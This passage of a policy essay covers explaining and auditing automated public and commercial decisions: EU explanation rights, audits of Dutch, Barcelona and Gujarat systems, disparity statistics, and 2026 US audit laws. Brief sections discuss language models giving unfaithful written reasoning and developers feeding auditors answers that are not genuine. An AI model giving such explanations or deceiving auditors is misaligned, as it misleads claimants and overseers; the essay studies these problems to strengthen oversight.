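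Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks unreliable on one test and almost perfect on the other. The tests measure different faults, and a vendor who advertises a single "faithfulness rate" should have to say which fault it measured. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are little evidence of how newer ones would score. We have some reason to trust written reasoning more when a problem is too hard to solve without it, as with a long calculation. That reason may not apply to benefit claims, since a model can refuse one without any calculation.

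An agency could adapt the method to its own decisions by submitting the same claim under two surnames. If one claimant wins and the other loses, and neither letter mentions the name, the letters are unfaithful. The agency would need to repeat the trial many times, because language models can give different answers to identical questions. A failure would be conclusive, but a pass would rule out only hidden influence from the surname, since the test can't detect the effect of a factor nobody thought to vary. Until an agency has done a lot of this testing, it should treat these letters as what Lazar calls mere justification, not as explanations.

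### What European law requires

The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk in an automated assessment. The agency cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received even indicated that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment it was supposed to explain.

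The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation. However complex the system, the explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. The Vienna court's expert had wanted the agency to disclose its formula and the value it had assigned to the woman on each factor. The judges thought that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be intelligible enough, but that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

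That last suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the lender in the example probably couldn't comply by mentioning only arrears, because the Court of Justice of the European Union also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data went into the decision. The word "actually" also makes an unfaithful explanation a breach of the law. It is less clear how the woman could discover the breach. The inconsistency in her case was obvious, but a more careful company could send a false explanation that fits the result.

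The judges ruled that a company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. They also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An authority that has the real formula can compare it with the letter, if it has the staff.

This right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some decisions in which an official or employee takes part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that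 it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes ones that assess benefit claims, creditworthiness and job applicants. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, say lawmakers deliberately made Article 86 of the Act wider than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. They read it as covering, in principle, any use of a system that is liable to influence the outcome substantially. They also think a deployer of a high-risk system can't avoid the duty to explain by claiming to have used the system only for a minor purpose.

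The gain may be modest, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, it will likely remain less important than the GDPR. Wendehorst and Dorffner concede that an earlier judgment on credit scoring had already removed much of the need for it by extending the GDPR's rule to scores on which someone else's decision heavily depends. The article's clearest addition is the duty to explain the system's role, so a claimant whose caseworker signed the refusal could learn that the caseworker was following a score.

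Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Parliament and the member states postponed many of the Act's other duties that summer, but the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among them. The postponement still affects it, because the rules that classify systems like these as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A deployer could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until then, and that the article therefore doesn't require it to explain anything. Someone whose loan application a computer rejects before that date would do better to rely on the GDPR.

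## What a third-party audit can establish

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a rule-based system to decide whom to investigate for fraud. Students qualified for the grant only if they lived away from their parents, and the system scored how likely they were to be lying about where they lived. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. The agency could have given any student a complete and accurate explanation of her score without mentioning ethnicity, because the rules didn't mention it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and that this went unnoticed for over ten years. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million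 in compensation.

No student could have discovered this from her own file. Algorithm Audit, an outside organisation, found it by comparing the risk scores with figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that software creates patterns outsiders can verify, because it decides thousands of cases in the same way.

Holstege and colleagues also tested a method for auditors who have no data on ethnicity. It sorts people into groups that the system treats differently. The system rated half the students in one group as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. An estimated 41% of that group had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. But the method sorted students by the same three facts the rules used, so anyone who read the rules could have predicted who would score highly. Connecting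 those students with ethnicity still required the statistics office's figures.

### What counts as an audit

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) sets out the usual classification of audits. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or its contractor examines a supplier's product, typically to check that it meets the contract. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines the product, typically against predetermined standards. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) is stricter and counts any auditor under contract to the developer as second-party. When the system makes decisions about citizens, the auditor must also be independent of the deployer, since an agency that bought faulty software may want to hide the faults as much as the vendor does.

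An impact assessment is a more open-ended search for what could go wrong, and it produces a list of risks. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who write from experience at an audit firm, say in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that an audit must determine whether the system meets each criterion. A certification is a statement that the system passed its audit. In a regulator's inspection, officials use legal powers and may be able to impose penalties, whereas an auditor can usually only report. The boundary is not sharp, and Lam and colleagues treat inspections by government agencies as one form of external audit.

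### An audit from start to finish

Barcelona's public employment agency uses a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers' vacancies. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the process for the audit firm Eticas, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. The agency's analysts draw up the shortlists, but the software determines which candidates they see.

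An auditor first sets the scope and criteria. Galdón-Clavell covered seven stages, from receiving a vacancy to handing over a shortlist, and this breadth changed the result. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, so an auditor who compared only these figures would have passed the system. But in jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. Candidates aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data, although this could be a fault in the dataset.

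The auditor should also choose the tests before seeing the results. Someone who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the system treats everybody alike. Holstege and colleagues adjusted for this and tested their groups on data they had set aside.

Lam and colleagues describe two ways for an auditor to get evidence. She can test the system herself, or the company can run the tests and she can verify its documents and calculations. They prefer verification, partly because an auditor may not judge her own tests impartially, but they concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. For decisions about benefits or liberty, rubber-stamping seems the greater danger, and a second auditor can check the first one's tests.

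Whoever runs the tests needs a sample that represents everyone the system affects, including the people it turned away. In Barcelona, nobody could draw such a sample because there was no record of the candidates TalentClue's search had left out.

The auditor next tests for errors and disparities, then examines the process around the software. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems often originate outside the model, for instance in what people use it for, and that deployers should therefore keep records from a system's commissioning through to its effects. An auditor who tested only SASSA's program would have missed the stale unemployment records and the ban on new evidence. In Barcelona, analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, so Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell whether the gaps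 came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of the leading AI developers, recommends that audit reports state their scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and that companies be allowed to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Even a good report achieves little if nobody sees it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American country's system for identifying children at risk. The model had missed roughly one in four of the children who ended up separated, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published the report.

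Finally, after the deployer repairs the faults, the auditor has to repeat the whole test, because a repair can leave the problem in place. If the Dutch agency had only stopped using distance from the parents' home, it would still have counted vocational education against students, and vocational students were also more likely to have a non-European background.

### What each kind of access reveals

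An auditor working without the company's cooperation has only the same access as the public. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, notes that such auditors often don't know what data a company collects or how it scores people. They can learn some of this from people who use their legal right to demand their own data from the company.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should at minimum have black-box access, which means they can submit cases of their own choosing and see the results. The paper compares this to crash-testing a car. Auditors can use this access to test situations that haven't arisen yet, and to repeat the same test after the developer replaces the model.

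Access to the training data and training procedure is no substitute for access to the model itself, because developers can produce very different models from the same data or by the same procedure. But such access can still reveal a questionable objective. Around 2017, Facebook's program for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts which provoked angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who saw how the program weighted reactions could have asked the company to justify it much earlier.

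Whether an auditor also needs to see inside the model depends on what she is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models and tested how well an auditor could estimate the difference between each model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger program for analysing the answers generally reduced her error far more than seeing the model's inner layers did. This is unsurprising, because she was estimating a property of the model's outputs.

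The result was the opposite when the developer cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different query. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess which ones were genuine, however many she collected. Seeing the inner layers helped considerably, though on average it left her far from certain. These were tiny models with five inputs and artificial data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real systems. But the experiment qualifies Cen and Alur's claim that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. The guarantee holds only if the answers really come from the system. An auditor could partly check this by resubmitting the files of people whose cases the deployer has already decided.

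Some faults appear only in internal records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) recommends that auditors also see documents such as descriptions of a company's methods and the findings of its own evaluations. In the case of Robodebt, no test of the averaging program would have revealed the unfavourable legal advice that the department left in draft.

### Testing for a disparity

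Suppose an employer's software assesses 200 men and 200 women and selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

impact ratio = (40 ÷ 200) / (60 ÷ 200) = 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

American guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. Galdón-Clavell uses the same benchmark but doesn't treat a lower ratio as a legal finding, and notes that EU and Spanish law set no such threshold.

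The ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The same software rejects 70% of the men and 80% of the women, so an auditor who counted rejections would divide 0.70 by 0.80 and get 0.875, which would pass. Lam and colleagues sensibly require companies to define the favourable outcome and justify their choice.

The difference between the selection rates is 10 percentage points, but another 400 applicants would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual formula for a 95% interval is:

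0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.10 ± 0.084

The interval therefore runs from about 2 to 18 points. It excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. A similar calculation for the impact ratio gives a range of about 0.47 to 0.94. The auditor can be fairly confident that the software selects women less often than men, but not that the true ratio is below 0.80.

Now suppose there are only 20 men and 20 women, and the software selects six of the men and four of the women. The impact ratio is still 0.67, but the interval runs from 17 points in the women's favour to 37 points in the men's. (The formula is rough for groups this small, but a more exact interval would also include zero.) The employer can't claim on this evidence that its software treats women equally, because the sample is too small to show much either way.

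An audit that uses a small sample can misidentify which group a model treats more harshly. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending and was somewhat harsher on Black people. More than 10% of the results from samples of 1,000 people suggested that the model was harsher on White people, as did 25% of the results from samples of 500. New York City's rules for auditing hiring software require enough data for "statistically significant" results, but Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave key elements of that requirement undefined.

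A significant gap doesn't prove discrimination either, so an auditor who finds one still has to investigate its cause. Galdón-Clavell had no data on candidates' skills or experience, which might legitimately explain some of the differences she found.

### When the auditor finds no errors

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she can't rule out an error rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, after *n* cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). In a system the size of SASSA's, with some 15 million people, a 1% error rate could mean 150,000 wrong decisions. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need 3,000 cases without a mistake.

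The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the error rate stays the same. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a simulation study of fraud detection, offers a statistical guarantee under similar, explicit assumptions: representative samples and a preset limit on how much the risk of error changes over time. The auditor must also be able to recognise a mistake. If she had checked SASSA's refusals only against applicants' bank records, she would have approved the refusal over the funeral money.

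### Measures of fairness that conflict

An auditor who tests for fairness has to choose a measure, and a system can pass on one and fail on another. Suppose fraud is twice as common in group A as in group B, and a model flags 80% of the frauds and 10% of the honest people in each group. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but a person it flags in group B is more likely to be honest than a person it flags in group A.

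| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds | 200 | 100 |
| Frauds flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Honest people flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Share of flagged people who are frauds | 67% | 47% |

The model has the same error rates for both groups, but it flags members of group A more often. Its flags are also less reliable for group B, where more than half of the people flagged are innocent. The agency could make flags equally reliable only by giving the groups different error rates. Better programming would not remove this conflict unless the model stopped flagging innocent people altogether.

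In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS's error rates across racial groups and found disparities, but the program's developer rejected its conclusions. Zaccour and colleagues blame disputes like this largely on auditors' poor access to data. Better data would settle some of them, but an auditor with every record in the table above would still not know which row should be equal. That choice belongs to whoever has the authority to decide how the agency trades off its errors.

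### Outcomes nobody observes

Deployers often never learn whether a refusal was a mistake. Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of them repay. The lender decided 97% of cases correctly if all 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, but 57% if all of them would have repaid. Its records are consistent with either figure because it never lent to those 400 people. To narrow the range, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, which costs money and may mean giving people loans they can't repay.

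The Dutch auditors had data on 298,882 students but knew the true outcome for only the 3,179 whom the agency had reviewed by hand. They therefore measured how often the system rated each group as high risk. That was enough to show unequal treatment, but not to compare error rates across the whole student population.

### Systems that change after the audit

The gap between the rates at which men and women reached Barcelona's shortlists fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's finding would have depended on the year it examined. Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the software or trying to close the gap. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period, from 18% to 9%, but that alone would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points. She can't say whether the process became fairer or whether the mix of candidates and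 vacancies changed.

A system that uses a learned model may change even during the audit period. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that TikTok's auditors said they could not determine whether changes to its recommendation system had worked as intended throughout the period, because the system continuously retrains on new data. Galdón-Clavell recommends that deployers monitor their systems continuously between audits. Firms like hers could profit from this, but without such monitoring a deployer would probably not notice a disparity that appeared the month after an audit.

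### Conformity and the right to use the system

Even a perfect audit shows only that a system met the chosen standard. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that analyses DNA evidence in criminal cases, and warns that audits can comply with a standard without achieving what its creators wanted. A better standard would fix some of this, but it would not address the objection that nobody should be using the system in the first place. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that companies can equalise decisions between groups relatively easily without answering this objection. Its example is facial analysis software, where equal accuracy for every race doesn't help if people fear that a government will use the software to oppress them.

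An auditor could check whether a system has legal authority. An auditor who examined Robodebt in 2015 and asked which law made averaged income proof of a debt could have reported that there was none. That might have spared hundreds of thousands of people a false debt, but an audit could not have given the department the legal power it lacked.

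## Why audits would be mandatory, and what makes an auditor independent

The usual argument for compulsory audits is that people subject to a system can't inspect it themselves, and citizens need evidence about it from someone they have reason to trust. The system's deployer may also be better off not knowing about its faults. The officials who left unfavourable legal advice about Robodebt in draft, for example, would probably not have invited an auditor in. If audits are voluntary, the deployers who ask for them will mostly be those with little to hide.

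### Whether audits have to be compulsory

People often can't inspect the systems that decide about them. The Dutch students, for example, could not have found the bias from their own files. But anyone who knew how Robodebt averaged income could have checked their own debt with a calculator. The case for an audit is therefore stronger for learned models, and for faults that show up only across many decisions, than for a short published rule.

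Deployers have much more reason to test for errors that hurt them than for errors that hurt others. A lender loses money on borrowers who default, so it has good reason to check how often it approves them. When it wrongly refuses an applicant, it loses a little profit without noticing, but the applicant may lose a house. A benefits agency saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, and investigating may create evidence that forces it to repay people.

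Voluntary audits could spread without a law where customers know about the software, trust the audits and can go elsewhere. Suppose ten lenders wrongly refuse 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of good applicants. If the best lender publishes an audit, applicants then assume that the other nine average 6%. The lender at 2% now has a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. But someone who needs the South African grant can't apply to another agency, so SASSA loses nothing by staying silent.

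Citizens need trustworthy evidence even when agencies behave well. If an agency tests its software honestly and reports no faults, citizens still can't tell its report from that of an agency that cheated, which is already a problem under Lazar's publicity requirement. The law firm Akerman similarly argues that laws that only require AI developers to publish safety plans leave the public to judge on a "buyer beware" basis. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, argues that government systems behind consequential decisions must be auditable, but this doesn't ensure that anyone audits them.

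### Cost, secrecy and immature standards

Audits cost money, and so does supervising the auditors. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year enrolling AI auditors and handling complaints about them, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill. A large deployer can easily afford its share of these costs. If an audit of SASSA's system cost R15 million, that would be about R1 for each person on it. A shop that uses bought software to screen six job applicants a year could not afford them as easily. The law could make the vendor pay for one audit of the product and require the shop only to show that it uses the product as the vendor intended.

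Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because an auditor can examine a model without publishing it. SB 315, Illinois's 2026 law on leading AI developers, requires that the auditor have access to all necessary materials and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). Deciding what the public may read afterwards is harder. A company could reasonably remove the model's weights from the published report, but if it also removed the criteria or the error rates, readers would have to trust the auditor's conclusion without being able to check it.

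Business groups also object that nobody yet knows how to audit AI properly. At a hearing on AB 1405, a Californian bill to register AI auditors, the state's Chamber of Commerce called the proposal "premature" because the field lacks objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, as Citizen Portal reported. That comparison assumes AI auditors have agreed standards similar to accounting rules, which the Chamber denies.

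The Chamber is probably right about audits that try to establish whether a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe. It is less persuasive about audits of a benefits system, because an auditor needs no new science to find that employment records are out of date or that nearly every appeal fails. The objection is therefore a reason to start with narrow audits that people already know how to do.

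The most troubling objection to compulsory audits is that they may protect bad systems. A minister can answer critics by pointing to a certificate, even if the auditor tested nothing the critics complained about. One remedy is to make auditors publish what they tested and what they found, not just that the system passed. But publishing the findings doesn't help if they are false, and an auditor who depends on the deployer for work has a reason to falsify them.

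### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. A factory that submits no report risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity. An audit firm can serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the firm's certification for a false report.

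These rules achieved very little. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (US$480) for an audit, although doing the work at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently saved money by skipping some measurements.

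The researchers then tried a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories and chose about half at random for a two-year reform, which had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks;
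- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this to roughly 5%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't alone explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories in the reformed group. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still lay just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

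The factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Part of the effect also comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

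Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a factory still chooses its auditor, she has reason to build a reputation for leniency even when engineers check some of her work. If she is assigned at random but the fee is too low, she will skip measurements. Without back-checks, the factory can pay her on the side.

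### How far the result applies to software

The incentive that Duflo and colleagues identified surely applies to software audits too, because an auditor who depends on a deployer for next year's contract is in much the same position as one who depends on a factory. The same remedy is less certain to work, and they warn that their findings may not carry over to other industries.

Back-checks should be easier for software than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, and the engineers typically arrived ten days after the auditor. With software, the regulator can keep a copy of the model and have a second auditor run the same cases. If the first auditor reported that the model refused 20 of them and it refuses 40, she would have to explain the difference. This would catch invented results. But a deployer could also prepare for a planned audit, just as a factory could burn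 less fuel on the day of a visit, so the regulator should sometimes compare the audited copy with decisions the deployer made in ordinary use.

The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. The state had already limited particulates in boiler smoke to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and everyone measured them with the same instruments. But two honest auditors of a fraud model might reach opposite verdicts because they used different measures of fairness. If the regulator paid them for agreeing, they would learn to choose whichever measure other auditors used. Someone with the authority to choose the measure must therefore do so before the regulator can reward accuracy.

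Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors. The Gujarat study drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and most of the factories made textiles, so one flat fee was workable. A regulator might find enough firms to audit hiring software, where the tests are fairly standard, but it could struggle to find more than a few that understand the largest AI models and don't already work for the companies that build them.

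Finally, the factories cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10% of them. If a regulator never penalises deployers, truthful audits may inform the public without changing the system. When the deployer is part of the government, the body that appoints and pays the auditor also has to be outside the ministry being audited.

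### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since 2023 to software that employers use in hiring and promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must have an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and tell candidates that they use the software. Employers who ignore these duties can face civil penalties, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit reveals a large disparity can publish the results and keep using the tool.

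The State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection on its enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In his report, published in December 2025, he called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Even if half of these were not real violations, the department would have missed most of the rest. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

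Better inspectors would help, but the law's design makes their job difficult. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and in practice the employer is the first to judge whether its own tool qualifies. Suppose a company's software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 30. The other 470 lost their chance because of the ranking, but the company may conclude that the law doesn't apply because the recruiter decides, and so publish nothing.

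An employer that publishes nothing may have no such software, may honestly believe that its software falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law. An inspector can't tell which from its website. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits. The announcement added that job applicants often don't know that AI is screening them. Those applicants can't be expected to complain about a missing audit.

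Gujarat had the same problem on a smaller scale. About 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, usually claiming that they weren't eligible. Reforming the auditors' pay didn't significantly change this. A law can reduce the problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare what software it uses in hiring and to give reasons for any exemption it claims. The inspector could then check a random sample of the exemptions and punish employers for false statements.

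The city hasn't solved this problem for its own departments either. Another state audit found that it relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many agencies failed to report theirs.

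### The audit measures of 2026

Most of the new American measures concern a different kind of audit. Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and make frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Wilson Sonsini explains that audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a wider shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to prove that their procedures work. It compares the law's audits with those that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms.

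According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the Illinois auditor must determine whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. A developer that promises little will therefore pass more easily, although an auditor might report a very thin framework as a gap. The public sees a summary, and Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the developer must also publish a redacted report within 30 days. MS Law Group, writing before the governor signed the bill, mentioned redacted versions only for regulators.

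California passed two laws in September 2026, and neither requires anyone to undergo an audit. SB 813 lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Its sponsor calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law requires these organisations to report on their methods every year, but not to publish what they find about a particular system (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit covered by the law must be on a public register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

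| Law | Who undergoes an audit | Who conducts it | Against what | Who sees the result | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use covered hiring software | An independent auditor | Differences between groups, with no pass mark | The public | Penalties for not auditing, publishing or giving notice |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor the developer retains | The developer's own safety framework | State regulators, and the public at least in summary | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones |
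| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | An organisation the state has designated | The organisation's methods, which the state reviews | No duty to publish | No automatic penalty |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody is obliged | A registered auditor | Rules for auditors only | The audited company | An auditor who breaks the rules can lose her registration |

Six technology companies also signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that fails an audit or never has one faces no penalty under it.

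Of the laws in the table, only New York's requires anyone to examine decisions about particular people. An Illinois auditor might confirm that a developer guards its model against theft and tests whether it could help someone build a weapon. But the auditor would learn nothing about how a benefits agency uses the same model to reject claims, because the agency chooses the rule, the records and the threshold. The Illinois law would not apply to SASSA's program at all, even though the program affects millions of people, because it only compares two numbers and is not a frontier model.

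### Choosing, paying and punishing auditors

Under the stricter definition in *Addressing the regulatory gap*, an auditor under contract to the developer isn't a third party. The Illinois auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, as Carahsoft summarises the rule, but the developer still retains her, so she has a reason to keep it happy if she hopes to return next year. SB 813 allows the company under assessment to pay market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a company from offering a bonus for a pass, but the company can still hire a more agreeable auditor next time, which is how factories in Gujarat could reward lenient auditors.

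Legislators often suggest making companies change auditors every few years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, supported this for company accounts in 2002, but it did not become law. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, so rotation alone looks like a weak safeguard. A lenient auditor who has to leave one client can still attract another. It would be better for a public body to assign auditors and collect their fees from the companies. That body could eventually draw auditors from California's register, although AB 1405 doesn't use the register that way.

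An auditor may also hope to get a job with the company she audits. AB 1405 forbids her to seek or accept one during the audit. An earlier version would have barred her from taking one for 12 months afterwards, which was a better rule because an informal understanding about a future job leaves very little evidence. According to DLA Piper, a federal discussion draft would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier developers, but the developers would still hire them.

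It is also unclear who could hold an auditor accountable for a bad report. California can remove her from the register or refer her to the attorney general. In Illinois, the fines are for breaches by the developer, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. SB 813 lets a court consider an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system, but doesn't let the audit settle the case. That is a sensible protection against certificates that shield bad systems, but it doesn't compensate a person who lost a job or a benefit because an auditor made up results.

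There is a good case for letting that person sue the auditor, since she bears the loss and has no contract to enforce. But if auditors had to pay for every fault they missed, they would either charge enormous fees or agree to test almost nothing. An auditor should be liable for reporting tests she never ran or concealing results, but not for missing a fault despite careful testing.

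## Appeal, courts and democratic oversight

Suing an auditor might bring a refused applicant compensation years later, but she needs money for food this month. Contestation would let her challenge the decision before someone who can change it. In the South African case, an applicant could ask an appeal body to consider a funeral bill and pay her the grant. The organisations that went to the High Court sought a ruling that the regulations behind such refusals were unlawful. Even if everything SASSA did was legal, Parliament could decide that the R624 threshold is too low, or that no program should search bank accounts. A country needs all of these powers, because each can help people or correct faults that the others miss.

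### Who each remedy helps

Suppose a faulty rule wrongly refuses a benefit to 10,000 people. If 5% of them appeal and the appeal body decides every case correctly, it corrects 500 refusals and leaves 9,500 in place. The agency might take the small number of appeals as a sign that the rule works. People need time, confidence and often help to appeal, so those who most need the money may be the least likely to try.

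A court can strike down the rule for all 10,000, but only if somebody sues and the rule is illegal. Litigation can also be slow. In the South African case, about 19 months passed between the High Court's judgment and the appeal hearing.

A legislature can change a rule that is lawful but bad without waiting for a lawsuit. But it is poorly suited to deciding whether a particular R3,000 paid for a funeral. Its members can't read 10,000 files, and it would be unfair if the result depended on which applicants knew their representative.

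Some harms don't appear in any single decision. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, points out that the combined effect of an AI system's decisions may be at fault even though people can, at least in principle, appeal against each one. If a fraud model sends investigators to one district far more often than to others, each visit may be defensible, but residents will still live under more suspicion than people elsewhere.

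### What a usable appeal needs

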